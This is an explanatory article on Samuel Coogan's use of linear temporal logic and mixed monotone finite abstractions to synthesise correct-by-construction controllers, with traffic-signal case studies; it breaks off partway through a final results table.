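# Samuel Coogan's use of temporal logic specifications in formal controller synthesis

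## From a temporal logic requirement to a controller

In formal controller synthesis, an area of control engineering, an algorithm designs the controller. An engineer supplies a mathematical model of the system and a requirement written in a formal language. The algorithm returns a rule for choosing the control input and a proof that the model meets the requirement under that rule. Engineers call such a rule a correct-by-construction controller. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, distinguish synthesis from verification, which checks whether an existing controller works. Computer scientists first posed both tasks for software and hardware. The proof covers only the model, so how well the guarantee applies to the actual road or robot depends on how accurately the model describes it.

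Samuel Coogan, a control theorist, has worked on these methods since his doctoral years. According to his home page, he received his Ph.D. from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2015, was an assistant professor at UCLA until 2017, and then joined Georgia Tech, where he is Associate Professor and Demetrius T. Paris Junior Professor. *Freeway traffic control from linear temporal logic specifications* (Coogan and Arcak, 2014), written with Berkeley professor Murat Arcak, covers ramp metering, which limits how many cars may enter a freeway. *Traffic Network Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Coogan, Aydin Gol and colleagues, 2014) covers traffic signals; it went online in August 2014 and appeared in a journal in June 2016. In 2015 Coogan and Arcak published a fast way to compute finite models of mixed monotone systems, whose update rule splits into an increasing and a decreasing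 part. Coogan's work on mobile robots with Mohit Srinivasan began circulating in 2019, and his *Publications* page dates the journal version to April 2021.

### What a temporal logic formula can express

Control design usually aims at one of a few standard goals, such as holding a system near an equilibrium or keeping it out of an unsafe region. Coogan and colleagues found that the leading methods for traffic signals were often designed only for high throughput or stable queues. The requirement "whenever this road fills, it later empties" concerns the order of events in time, which none of these goals covers. A queue can be stable at a level where the road never empties, and a network can move many cars while one side street stays jammed. An engineer also cannot phrase the requirement as a region to avoid, because it permits a full road.

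Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, is a language for requirements of this kind. Its basic statements, or observations, are true or false at each time step: "road 2 holds at most 10 vehicles", "the left signal is red". A system that runs for ever produces an infinite sequence, each entry of which is the set of observations true at that step. A formula is either true or false of the whole sequence. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→), LTL has these temporal operators:

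- ○φ, "next φ": φ is true of the sequence that starts one step later.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that one.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ": φ is true now or at some later step. This is shorthand for "true U φ".
- □φ, "always φ": φ is true now and at every later step. This is shorthand for ¬◇¬φ.

The requirement about the road becomes □(full → ◇empty), which means "at every step, if the road is full, then at some later step it is empty". The formula □(a → ○b) coordinates two intersections by requiring that whenever the first signal releases its traffic (a), the second releases its own (b) one step later.

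Operators can also nest, and then their order matters. □◇Low means that at every step the queue is Low then or later, so it is Low infinitely often. ◇□Low means that from some step on the queue is always Low. A queue that alternates between Low and High forever satisfies the first formula but not the second.

The "eventually" operator sets no deadline, so a road that empties after a week still satisfies the formula. An engineer can impose a deadline with a chain of "next" operators, but Coogan, Arcak and Belta (2016) point out in *Formal Methods for Control of Traffic Flow* that this often makes the automata used in synthesis large. Signal temporal logic, which attaches explicit time intervals to the operators, is one alternative.

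### The synthesis procedure

The formula that the controlled system must satisfy is the specification. The standard route from a specification to a controller, which Coogan and colleagues set out in their 2016 tutorial, starts from a model in discrete time:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t), d(t))

Here x is the state, such as the number of vehicles on each road. The input u comes from a finite list, such as the possible signal settings. The disturbance d is what nobody controls, such as arriving cars. The only assumption about d is that it stays within a known set, and the controller must succeed for every sequence of disturbances from that set.

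The state x varies continuously, but the algorithms that handle LTL need finitely many states. The engineer therefore first divides the state space into finitely many regions, chosen so that each observation is either true throughout a region or false throughout it. Each region becomes one state of a transition system, which lists the states that may follow each state and action. If the model can move from some point in region q to some point in region q′ under input u and some allowed disturbance, then the list for q and u must include q′. The transition system may also include transitions that the model can never make. A transition system built this way is a finite abstraction of the model.

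Software then translates the formula into a Rabin automaton, a machine with finitely many modes that updates its mode at each step based on the observation it reads. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (G, B) of sets of modes. The machine accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, it visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. For □(a → ◇b), two modes are enough: m₀, in which no b is required, and m₁, in which the machine is waiting for b. It starts in m₀, moves to m₁ when it reads a without b, and returns to m₀ when it reads b. With the single pair G = {m₀} and B empty, it accepts exactly the sequences in which every a is accompanied or later followed by b. Every LTL formula has such an automaton, though in the worst case the number of modes is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

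This type of automaton is chosen because of the disturbance. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that without a disturbance, a simpler Büchi automaton is enough, and synthesis amounts to searching a graph for a path that leads into a suitable loop. A Büchi automaton may be nondeterministic, with several possible next modes for the same observation, and the right choice can depend on what happens later. Because a disturbance makes later events unpredictable, the controller needs an automaton whose mode is determined by the past alone, and for some formulas no deterministic Büchi automaton exists.

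Next the algorithm forms the product of the abstraction and the automaton, which runs the two in parallel. Each state of the product consists of the system's current region and the automaton's current mode. The algorithm then solves a game on the product in which the controller picks an input and an adversary picks the next region from the list for that input. The controller wins if the automaton accepts the resulting infinite sequence. Known algorithms solve such games in time polynomial in the numbers of regions, modes and transitions, and factorial in the number of acceptance pairs, which is one for many practical specifications. They return the set of regions from which the controller can win, and an input for each pair of region and mode.

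The controller in the signal box therefore consists of two lookup tables. The first gives the input for the current region and mode, and the second gives the next mode. The controller's only memory is the current mode, and its only measurement is which region the system occupies. Running it takes little computation, since most of the work is in computing the tables beforehand.

The controller also works on the original model. Any trajectory of the model under the controller passes through a sequence of regions. The rule for building the abstraction puts every step of that sequence on the list of moves, so the sequence is a possible play of the game, and the controller wins every play. Since all points in a region share the same observations, the trajectory also satisfies the formula. Superfluous moves on the list don't invalidate this argument, because they only give the adversary more options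 than the real disturbance has.

### A queue with two states

A single road at a traffic light illustrates the procedure. The queue is either Low or High, and the light is either red or green.

| Signal | Next state from Low | Next state from High |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Low or High | High |
| Green | Low | Low |

The specification □◇Low ∧ □◇red requires the queue to be Low infinitely often and the signal to be red infinitely often, the latter for the sake of the cross street. Keeping the signal green all the time violates the second requirement, and keeping it red all the time fails the first because the adversary can send the queue to High, where it stays.

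The controller wins with "red when Low, green when High". Whenever the queue is High, green brings it to Low in one step, so it is Low at least every second step. The light is red each time the queue is Low, so both happen infinitely often, whatever the adversary does.

An automaton for this specification can use just three modes, "waiting for Low", "waiting for red" and "round complete". It accepts a run that completes infinitely many rounds. In all six pairs of queue state and mode, the winning input can depend on the queue alone, so this controller needs no memory.

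If few cars arrive and the queue stays Low, this controller keeps the light red for ever and the waiting cars never leave. The specification allows this. Adding □◇green rules it out, but the controller then needs memory. A rule based only on the queue must always show the same colour when the queue is Low. If that colour is green, the queue stays Low and the light never turns red. If it is red, the adversary can keep the queue Low so that the light never turns green. A controller that stores the last colour and alternates satisfies the specification from either state, since the queue is Low after every green.

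### When the search fails

If the algorithm finds no winning strategy, then the abstraction has none, but the model may still have one. Suppose that Low means 0 to 10 vehicles and High means more than 10 and up to 40, that green releases up to 20 vehicles per step, and that no cars arrive during green. Green reduces a queue of 15 to Low, but it reduces a queue of 40 only to 20, which is still High. The abstraction must therefore list both Low and High as successors of High under green. The adversary can then answer every green with High, so no strategy satisfies the specification in the abstraction, even though two greens in a row clear any queue in the model.

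Each move on the list is genuine here, but the sequence is spurious because the queue cannot remain High through green after green. Splitting High at 30 vehicles fixes this, since green then takes the upper part into the lower part and the lower part to Low. Coogan and colleagues mention two other remedies: having the abstraction record earlier regions, and adding to it the fact that the system cannot stay in certain regions forever. They regard some conservatism as unavoidable except for a few special classes of systems. So when a search fails, the engineer does not know whether to refine the regions or give up on the specification, which may be impossible to meet.

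### The cost of the finite abstraction

Refinement is easy with one road but becomes difficult with many, since ten roads with three intervals each give 59,049 regions. For every region and every input, the algorithm has to find the one-step reachable set, which is all the states the system can be in one time step later, and then determine which regions that set intersects.

In the freeway paper, Coogan and Arcak modelled the freeway as a chain of segments whose update rule is piecewise affine: within each of finitely many polytopes (flat-sided bodies in any number of dimensions), the next state is a linear function of the current one plus a constant. Such a rule turns polytopes into polytopes, so a computer can find the reachable set exactly, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of segments. In 2016 Coogan and colleagues wrote that many abstraction and synthesis techniques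 could not handle more than two or three state variables. A traffic network has one state variable for every road. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) still calls LTL synthesis for nonlinear systems with disturbances "extremely challenging".

Coogan avoids computing the reachable set exactly by enclosing it in a box. The box may add moves that the real system cannot make, which gives the adversary more options, but the guarantee holds as long as the abstraction omits no real move. For mixed monotone systems, finding the box for one region and one input takes two evaluations of a single function, however many variables the system has. The number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of roads.

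## Computing a finite model of a mixed monotone system

Coogan's method of enclosing the reachable set relies on knowing how each variable affects the next state. With the control input fixed, the model is x(t+1) = F(x(t), d(t)). The notation x ≤ x′ means that no coordinate of x is larger than the same coordinate of x′, and d ≤ d′ means the same for disturbances. The system is monotone if x ≤ x′ and d ≤ d′ always imply F(x, d) ≤ F(x′, d′), so that raising the state or disturbance never lowers any coordinate of the next state.

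Every state in a box lies between the box's lowest and highest corners. In a monotone system, the next state from any point in the box therefore lies between the next states of those two corners. Moor and Raisch used this fact in 2002 to abstract monotone systems without disturbances. The bound fails for many other systems, such as a beetle population whose adults eat eggs, where more adults today can mean fewer larvae in two weeks.

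In 2015 Coogan and Arcak, in *Efficient Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems*, extended the two-corner idea to systems with both increasing and decreasing effects. A system is mixed monotone if there is a function f(x, d, y, e) of two states and two disturbances with these properties:

- f(x, d, x, d) = F(x, d), so f agrees with the model when the two pairs are equal.
- Raising x or d never lowers any coordinate of f.
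- Raising y or e never raises any coordinate of f.

Such an f is called a decomposition function. It is increasing in its first pair of arguments and decreasing in its second. For example, if F = G − H, where G and H are both increasing, then G(x, d) − H(y, e) is a decomposition function. If the system is monotone, F itself can be used as the decomposition function.

Gouzé and Hadeler (1994) and Smith (2006, 2008) studied such decompositions to analyse stability. Coogan and Arcak extended Smith's definition to include disturbances and applied it to finite abstraction.

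### Why two evaluations are enough

Take a box of states from x⁻ to x⁺ and a box of disturbances from d⁻ to d⁺. For any x and d in these boxes,

f(x⁻, d⁻, x⁺, d⁺) ≤ f(x, d, x⁺, d⁺) ≤ f(x, d, x, d) = F(x, d).

The first inequality holds because raising the first pair cannot lower f, and the second holds because lowering the second pair cannot lower f. The same argument with the corners exchanged gives F(x, d) ≤ f(x⁺, d⁺, x⁻, d⁻). The one-step reachable set therefore lies in the box between f(x⁻, d⁻, x⁺, d⁺) and f(x⁺, d⁺, x⁻, d⁻), so computing the box takes only two evaluations of f.

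A decomposition function is easy to write down when no partial derivative of F changes sign on the domain. The signs may differ between variables and between coordinates of F. The i-th coordinate of f is the formula for Fᵢ with each variable whose partial derivative is nonpositive replaced by its copy from the second pair. Each bound is the value of Fᵢ at some corner of the two boxes. The model attains every bound, so no smaller box contains the reachable set.

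Coogan and Arcak illustrate this with a system whose variables are all nonnegative:

F₁ = 5x₁ − x₂³ + 5d₁²
F₂ = x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 6d₁d₂

F₁ decreases in x₂, and F₂ decreases in d₁ and d₂. No other variable has a decreasing effect, so the decomposition function is:

f₁ = 5x₁ − y₂³ + 5d₁²
f₂ = x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 6e₁e₂

Let x range from (0.6, 0.3) to (1, 1) and d from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.3). For the lower corner, x and d take their lowest values while y and e take their highest:

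f₁ = 5(0.6) − 1³ + 5(0)² = 2
f₂ = 0.6² + 3(0.6)(0.3) − 6(0.3)(0.3) = 0.36

For the upper corner the roles are reversed:

f₁ = 5(1) − 0.3³ + 5(0.3)² = 5.423
f₂ = 1² + 3(1)(1) − 6(0)(0) = 4

The next state therefore lies in the box from (2, 0.36) to (5.423, 4). Evaluating F at the two corners, as one would for a monotone system, gives the box from (2.973, 0.9) to (4.45, 3.46), which leaves out states the system can reach.

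Even the smallest enclosing box usually contains unreachable states. In the example, F₁ equals 2 only if x = (0.6, 1) and d₁ = 0, and F₂ is then 2.16, so the system cannot reach the corner (2, 0.36). If a region of the partition overlaps the box only at that corner, the abstraction gains a false transition.

### Finding a decomposition function

Coogan explains in a later tutorial, *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, that under mild conditions every system has a decomposition function and is therefore mixed monotone. The tightest decomposition function consists of the minimum and maximum of each Fᵢ over the box. Often no formula for these exists, and finding them numerically means solving an optimisation problem for every box. In practice, the method therefore needs a decomposition function that is quick to evaluate.

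One method works for systems whose derivatives change sign but are bounded above or below. If the derivative of F in some variable is never below −c, then F(x) + cx is increasing in that variable, and F(x) + c(x − y) is a decomposition function. However, the resulting box is looser. For F(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, c is 2 and the bounds are −3 and 5, although the true range is 0 to 1.

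### Building the list of transitions

The engineer supplies a box partition of the state space, a decomposition function for each control input, and a disturbance set made up of one or more boxes. For each combination of input, partition box, and disturbance box, the algorithm evaluates the input's decomposition function twice to get an enclosure of the reachable set. It then adds every partition box that overlaps this enclosure to the list of possible next states for that input and starting box.

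On a regular grid, the algorithm finds the boxes that overlap an enclosure one coordinate at a time. It locates the intervals that contain the enclosure's lower and upper bounds, then selects those intervals and all the ones between them. The work per enclosure grows with the sum of the interval counts across coordinates, not their product. For an irregular partition, the algorithm compares each enclosure with every box, so the total time grows with the square of the number of boxes.

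The method needs two evaluations for each combination of partition box, input and disturbance box. Coogan and Arcak contrast this with polyhedral methods, whose computation grows exponentially with dimension. A box in ten dimensions, for example, has 1,024 corners. They treat the time for one evaluation of f as constant, which is reasonable only if each variable depends on few others.

Some competing methods need just one evaluation per box and input, but they rely on a known relationship between nearby trajectories, such as a limit on how fast they can drift apart. In *Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems with Discrete and Continuous Inputs* (2016), an extended version of the paper, Coogan and Arcak object that this relationship must hold throughout the state space, so it is often conservative and requires a finer grid.

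None of this slows the exponential growth in the number of boxes. Coogan and Arcak suggest using knowledge of the particular system to choose fewer boxes, but leave general techniques for doing so to future research.

### False self-loops

A single false transition can leave the controller without a winning strategy. In the two-state queue of the previous section, green always takes High to Low, and the strategy "red when Low, green when High" wins. If a loose enclosure adds a transition from High to High under green, the adversary can choose High after every signal and keep the queue there forever. No strategy then satisfies □◇Low from High, although the real queue drops to Low at the first green.

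Coogan and Arcak give a test that detects many such self-loops. For example, if High covers 10 to 40 vehicles and the enclosure after one green covers 0 to 12, a queue that is still High must hold 10 to 12 vehicles. The algorithm then encloses the next states of this narrower range. If the new enclosure is 0 to 3, it does not overlap High, so no queue can stay High through two greens in a row. If there is still an overlap, the algorithm repeats the step, and the test is inconclusive if an overlap remains after a preset number of repetitions.

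Coogan and Arcak call a region stuttering if the abstraction can stay in it for ever but the system cannot. When verifying a system with no control input against a formula without "next", software can delete the region's self-loop. Such a formula has the same truth value whether the system spends one step in a region or five, so the deletion excludes only an endless stay, which the test has shown to be impossible. In synthesis the self-loop remains, but the game can forbid the adversary from using it for ever. Under that rule, the strategy "red when Low, green when High" wins again.

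### Verifying a beetle model

The first case study in the 2015 paper is a verification problem without a controller. It concerns a published model of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*, with x₁ larvae, x₂ pupae, x₃ adults and a time step of two weeks:

x₁(t+1) = 7.88 x₃ exp(−0.014x₁ − 0.011x₃)
x₂(t+1) = 0.839 x₁
x₃(t+1) = x₂ exp(−0.0047x₃) + 0.5 x₃

The exponential terms describe cannibalism of eggs and pupae. The sign test fails for this model because more adults increase the next larval count when x₃ is below about 91 and decrease it above that. A decomposition function is still easy to find by putting y inside the exponentials and x everywhere else.

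In laboratory experiments the number of larvae oscillates. Coogan and Arcak checked a consequence of this behaviour:

□((x₁ ≤ 10 ∧ x₃ ≥ 40) → ◇(x₁ ≥ 150))

The LTL formula requires that whenever there are at most 10 larvae and at least 40 adults, there are later at least 150 larvae. Computing the abstraction for a partition into 2,376 boxes took 4,752 evaluations of f and less than a second on a personal computer. Coogan and Arcak used the self-loop test to delete 14 self-loops, which matters because a single false self-loop on a box with few larvae can make the check fail. SPIN, a standard program for checking finite models against LTL formulas, then confirmed the formula in 103 seconds.

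### Continuous inputs

The 2015 algorithm assumes a finite list of inputs. In the extended version, Coogan and Arcak treat models of the form x(t+1) = F(x, d) + Bu, where B is a matrix and u can take any value in a polytope. For each box and each block of target boxes, they compute the set of all inputs that are certain to move the system from the box into the block, rather than putting a grid on the inputs.

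If the two-point bound places the next state without control between r⁻ and r⁺, and the target block extends from s⁻ to s⁺, then any input u with s⁻ − r⁻ ≤ Bu ≤ s⁺ − r⁺ guarantees that the next state lies in the target block. For example, if a queue would hold 20 to 35 vehicles at the next step and the target is 10 to 30, a controller that can remove u extra vehicles must choose u between 5 and 10. Each such set of inputs becomes one action of the transition system, and the controller may pick any input from the set, such as the one that requires the least control effort. The complexity of the polyhedral computations grows exponentially with the number of inputs but not with the number of state variables.

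*Abstraction of Continuous-time Systems Based on Feedback Controllers and Mixed Monotonicity* uses continuous inputs differently, making each action a feedback controller that steers the system from one region towards another. The abstraction has as many states as the standard one but fewer transitions.

### Random disturbances

A worst-case disturbance is a conservative assumption if extreme values are rare. With Maxence Dutreix of Georgia Tech, Coogan adapted the method to systems x(t+1) = F(x) + w, where w is random noise. Their paper *Efficient Verification for Stochastic Mixed Monotone Systems* assumes that the components of w are independent and that each has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. The probability of moving from one box to another depends on where in the first box the system starts, so the finite model assigns each transition an interval of probabilities.

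The two-point bound first gives a box that contains F(x) for every x in the starting box. To get the upper end of the transition probability interval, the algorithm centres the noise at the point in this box that makes landing in the target most likely. For the lower end, it uses the point that makes this least likely. Both calculations work one coordinate at a time. Verification then gives each box in the partition an interval for the probability of meeting the specification. If the specification requires at least 80% and the interval runs from 70% to 90%, the box remains undecided and the partition needs refining.

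Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*, extended the method to all LTL formulas and refined more selectively. Their algorithm compares the best and worst cases that the intervals allow, follows the paths from undecided boxes, and splits the boxes that contribute most to the doubt. The two papers report these results:

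| Case study | State variables | Final boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, first requirement | 2 | 210 | 1.14 s |
| Linear system, second requirement | 2 | 452 | 14.3 s |
| Merge of three roads | 3 | 16,403 | 15 h 35 min |
| Bistable switch, first requirement | 2 | 3,531 | 1 h 56 min |
| Bistable switch, second requirement | 2 | 4,845 | 3 h 15 min |

For the linear system, an earlier sampling-based method had taken 4.8 and 51.4 hours to reach the same precision. Dutreix and Coogan could not tell how much of the gain came from the faster abstraction and how much from better refinement. Narrowing the permitted probability interval from 0.05 to 0.001 for the first requirement raised the number of boxes from 210 to 10,388 and the time to 33 minutes.

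Dutreix and Coogan compared refinement strategies on a bistable switch, a system with two stable resting points. For the first requirement, they set the algorithm to stop once the undecided area had fallen to 0.13. Their older strategy, which splits every undecided box, still left an undecided area of 0.2137 after 2 hours and 58 minutes.

These two papers cover verification but not controller design. *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) added synthesis for systems that switch between finitely many modes. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) noted that defining mixed monotonicity for random systems in general, in terms of their transition probabilities, was an open problem.

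### Recent work on monotone systems

*Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, including Arcak, 2026) presents two abstractions of a monotone system, so that a failed search for a controller can sometimes show that none exists. A controller for the first abstraction also works on the real system. If the second has no controller, neither does the real system. If only the second has a controller, the real system may or may not have one, but a finer partition narrows the gap between the two abstractions by a provable amount. The result covers only specifications that remain true when every value in a behaviour decreases, such as keeping queues below a limit.

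Other researchers have given up some of LTL's expressiveness to handle far more variables. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, train neural networks to certify that a monotone system never enters an unsafe set. Their method needs a simulator but not the system's equations, and under mild assumptions the number of simulator queries grows only linearly with the number of state variables. Their examples include a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Trajectory-Based Safety of Monotone Systems*, construct certificates from a small number of recorded trajectories instead of a simulator. Both methods prove only safety, so neither can handle a requirement such as "whenever this road fills, it later empties".

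## Synthesising traffic signal controllers

Road networks suit Coogan's method because they have many state variables, each depending on only a few neighbours. Coogan and colleagues base their signal controllers on a queue model with one state variable per link (a one-way stretch of road that ends at a junction).

### The queue model

The state xᵢ is the number of vehicles queuing on link i, from zero up to the link's capacity Kᵢ. The model treats traffic as a fluid, so a queue may hold 12.5 vehicles. At each time step every signal shows one of its phases, each of which gives green to a particular set of incoming links. A link with a red light releases nothing. A link with a green light releases the smallest of these amounts:

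- its queue, xᵢ
- its saturation flow, cᵢ, which is the most vehicles that can leave in one step
- (αᵢⱼ/βᵢⱼ)(Kⱼ − xⱼ), for each link j that its traffic turns into

The turn ratio βᵢⱼ is the fraction of vehicles leaving link i that turn into link j, and αᵢⱼ is the share of link j's free space open to traffic from link i. If link j has six free spaces, all open to link i, and half of the vehicles leaving link i turn into link j, link i can release up to 12 vehicles.

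The queue on a link at the next time step is its current queue, minus the vehicles it releases, plus the vehicles that enter from upstream links and from outside the network. Only the arrivals from outside are a disturbance, and the model assumes a known upper limit on them.

Because the outflow is a minimum over all downstream links, one full link holds back every vehicle at the junction, including those heading elsewhere. Coogan and colleagues note in their 2016 tutorial that researchers have observed this effect even on freeways with many lanes.

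### Why traffic is mixed monotone

An example from the tutorial shows how congestion on one link can reduce the flow into another. Link 1 has a queue of 40 and a saturation flow of 20, and its traffic splits evenly between links 2 and 3, which can each hold 50 vehicles. If link 3 holds 30 vehicles, it has enough space for link 1 to release all 20, and 10 of them enter link 2. If link 3 holds 45, it has space for only five more, so link 1 releases only 10 vehicles. Link 2 then receives five instead of 10, and its next queue is five vehicles shorter.

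The network is therefore not monotone, and the simple two-corner bound fails. Suppose link 2 starts with 15 to 30 vehicles and link 3 with 30 to 45, while link 2 releases five vehicles and gains five to eight from outside. Evaluating the model at the lowest and highest corners gives a next queue on link 2 of 25 to 38 vehicles, but the true range is 20 to 43. The decomposition function gives the true range by pairing the lowest value for link 2 with the highest for link 3, and the highest for link 2 with the lowest for link 3.

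This works because every influence in the network has a fixed sign:

- A longer queue upstream sends more vehicles or the same number, so it never shortens the next queue.
- A longer queue downstream lets fewer vehicles out or the same number, so it never shortens the next queue either.
- A longer queue on an adjacent link, which starts at the same junction, never lengthens the next queue.
- Links farther away have no effect within one step.

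A link's effect on its own queue is harder to determine. An extra vehicle in the queue may leave or stay during the step, and the space it occupies can reduce the inflow by up to one vehicle. If it leaves and also reduces the inflow, a longer queue at one step leads to a shorter queue at the next. For example, a link might have capacity 25 and saturation flow 20, and be fed by a link that could send 20 vehicles. If 10 vehicles are waiting, all of them leave and 15 enter. If 12 are waiting, all of them leave but only 13 enter.

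Coogan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming cⱼ ≤ Kⱼ − (βᵢⱼ/αᵢⱼ)cᵢ for every link j and every link i upstream of it. Link j then blocks upstream traffic only when its queue is longer than cⱼ. An extra vehicle on link j cannot leave in that step, so at worst it takes the place of the vehicle it keeps from entering.

Saturation flows are measured in vehicles per step, so a short enough time step always satisfies the assumption. In the corridor study described next, the condition for links 1 and 2 holds at 15-second steps (20 ≤ 50 − 10) but would fail at 30-second steps (40 ≤ 50 − 20). Coogan and Arcak regard a violation as a sign that the step is too long to capture how queues behave.

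### A corridor with four signals

The main case study of Coogan and colleagues is a main road of four consecutive links, with a signal at the end of each link and six cross-street links feeding the four junctions. In each 15-second time step, main-road links release up to 20 vehicles and cross-street links up to 10. Each signal gives green to either the main road or the cross street, so there are 16 possible signal settings.

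The specification has three parts:

- Every signal serves its cross street infinitely often.
- Eventually each main link holds at most 30 vehicles, and this remains true for ever.
- The signal at the fourth junction keeps each phase for at least two steps, for example to give pedestrians time to cross.

The limit of 30 prevents congestion. Links 2, 3 and 4 can hold 50 vehicles, so a queue of 30 leaves enough space for everything the upstream links can send.

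Coogan and colleagues divided the state space into 408 boxes. Because parts of the specification concern the signals, each state of the transition system also includes the last signal setting, which gives 408 × 16 = 6,528 states. The Rabin automaton has 62 modes and one acceptance pair, so its product with the transition system has up to 404,736 states.

On a laptop, computing the abstraction took 22.4 seconds, building the product took 30.9 minutes and solving the game took 15.5 minutes. Mixed monotonicity made the abstraction quick to compute, and the other two steps together took more than 100 times as long. Coogan and colleagues used a solver written in MATLAB and expected an optimised version in C or C++ to be much faster.

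The number of boxes is small for ten links, since a full grid with only two intervals per link would have 1,024. Coogan and colleagues instead used an irregular partition, with larger boxes where the network holds few vehicles.

### Two smaller networks

Two other studies used full grids on smaller networks:

| | Corridor | Two junctions | Five links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Signals | 4 | 2 | 3 |
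| Signal settings | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Boxes | 408 | 3,600 | 3,456 |
| Automaton modes | 62 | 46 | 29 |
| Time for abstraction | 22.4 s | 43.8 s | 35 s |
| Time for product and game | 46.4 min | not reported | 43 min (game) |

The two-junction network comes from a 2015 paper by Coogan and Arcak. They replaced the sharp limit min(x, c) on a link's outflow with the smooth curve c(1 − exp(−x/c)), and counted only three quarters of the free space on a link as available because some vehicles are still driving towards the queue. Methods that need a piecewise affine model cannot handle this curve directly, but the sign of each influence stays fixed, so the two-point bound still applies.

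Their specification requires both signals to serve the cross streets infinitely often and the two inner main links to eventually stay below 40 vehicles. Whenever the queue on either outer main link exceeds 40, it must later fall below 30.

The tutorial by Coogan and colleagues uses the five-link network as its case study. The specification requires that whenever either of two inner links holds more than 30 vehicles, there must be a later time when both hold at most 10. For each box and signal setting, the abstraction lists an average of 73.9 possible next boxes. The controller wins the game from every starting state, even though the adversary can choose any of these boxes.

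### Comparison with fixed-time signals

Coogan and colleagues simulated the corridor with random arrivals under two controllers. The first was a fixed plan that switched all four signals together and gave the main road and the cross streets equal turns of a few steps. Under this plan, links 2, 3 and 4 repeatedly filled to capacity. The second, the synthesised controller, gave the main road green when its queues grew and served the cross streets when doing so did not cause congestion.

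This fixed plan performs poorly in the simulation, but another satisfies the whole specification in the model. Every signal in that plan gives the main road four steps and the cross street two. A main link gains at most 10 vehicles per step. When its signal is green and there is space downstream, it releases 20 per step, or its whole queue if that is shorter. Nothing downstream blocks link 4, so four green steps reduce its queue to at most 10, even from 50, and two red steps then raise it to at most 30. From then on link 4 always has space, so the same argument applies to link 3, then link 2, then link 1. If each road instead gets three steps, the red phase can raise the queue from 10 to 40, which exceeds the limit.

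Fixed signals can achieve the same result here, but synthesis finds a controller without anyone having to work out a good plan, and the controller can give the cross streets more time when the main road is quiet.

### Limits of the guarantee

The proof assumes that the turn ratios are known and constant. If drivers take another route because of an accident, the real network can change state in ways the abstraction does not include, and the guarantee no longer applies. The same is true if more vehicles arrive than the assumed limit. Coogan and colleagues also point out that the model treats all vehicles alike, although trucks take up more space, and that it cannot rule out collisions because it does not represent individual vehicles.

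When a link at the edge of the network is full, further arrivals cannot enter and the model does not count them. In the corridor study, link 1 at the first junction can receive 10 vehicles per step and releases at most 20, so under maximum arrivals it needs green at least half the time to stay below its limit. Cross-street links 5 and 6 then have green at most half the time, and each releases on average at most five vehicles per step but can receive 10. If arrivals stay at the maximum, at least half of the vehicles arriving at these two links cannot enter. The controller still satisfies the specification because it sets no limit on cross-street queues.

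As an alternative, Coogan and colleagues suggest adding an extra state for overflow and requiring the system never to enter it. Under the corridor study's arrival limits, no controller could meet that requirement, so the search would fail, but the overload would at least not be hidden.

The specification also sets no deadlines, so a controller can satisfy "infinitely often" while making a cross street wait an hour for each green phase. Adding deadlines usually enlarges the automaton, and solving the game already takes most of the computation time. The tutorial suggests that a probabilistic requirement may suit traffic better, such as keeping a link uncongested with 95% probability.

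### Larger networks

*Sparsity-Sensitive Finite Abstraction* (2017) handles more links by using the fact that distant links do not affect each other within one step. Its algorithm produces the same abstraction as a brute-force computation. The number of operations grows linearly with the number of state variables, though exponentially with a measure of how closely the variables interact. Its examples include a safety controller for a traffic network with 12 state variables. For a network with 51, the paper reports an abstraction but no controller, so the difficulty of solving the synthesis game remains.

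Sadraddini and Belta (2018), in *Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems*, synthesise controllers without the boxes or the game. They keep the network in states where no full link blocks the traffic behind it, which removes the only negative influence and makes the network monotone in those states. They also allow only requirements that remain true when queues get shorter. The trajectory with maximum arrivals then bounds all others, so a signal timetable that works for it works for every permitted pattern of arrivals.

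To find a timetable, they solve a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If, in the worst case, no queue is longer at the end of the timetable than at the start, the signals can repeat the timetable for ever. Their method uses signal temporal logic, so requirements can include deadlines.

Their example has 53 links, 14 signalled junctions and four ramp meters. The specification forbids congestion at all times and requires any side road with more than five vehicles to return to five or fewer within three steps. The solver took under six seconds to find a timetable with a repeating five-step cycle. A grid with only two intervals per link would have 2⁵³ boxes, about nine quadrillion.

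The timetable method scales better, but its guarantee holds only if the initial queues are no longer than those the timetable was computed for, whereas the corridor controller can start from any state, including a congested one. A fixed timetable also does not adjust to the actual queues. When Sadraddini and Belta measured the queues and re-optimised the signals at every step, total delay over 40 steps fell from 2,299 to 1,843 vehicle-steps, and the specification still held.

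Repeated optimisation becomes slow in a larger network. *Formal Synthesis of Distributed Optimal Traffic Control Policies* (Sadraddini, Rudan and Belta, 2017) therefore splits an 84-link network, inspired by the Boston–Cambridge area, into smaller parts. Each part has a contract: it guarantees a limit on the traffic it sends to its neighbours at each step of a repeating cycle, and assumes that its neighbours keep to their own limits. A single 8.6-second computation finds contracts that all parts can keep.

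The results for 45 steps of 20 seconds were:

| Controller | Longest computation per step | Total delay (vehicle-steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | none | 4,786 |
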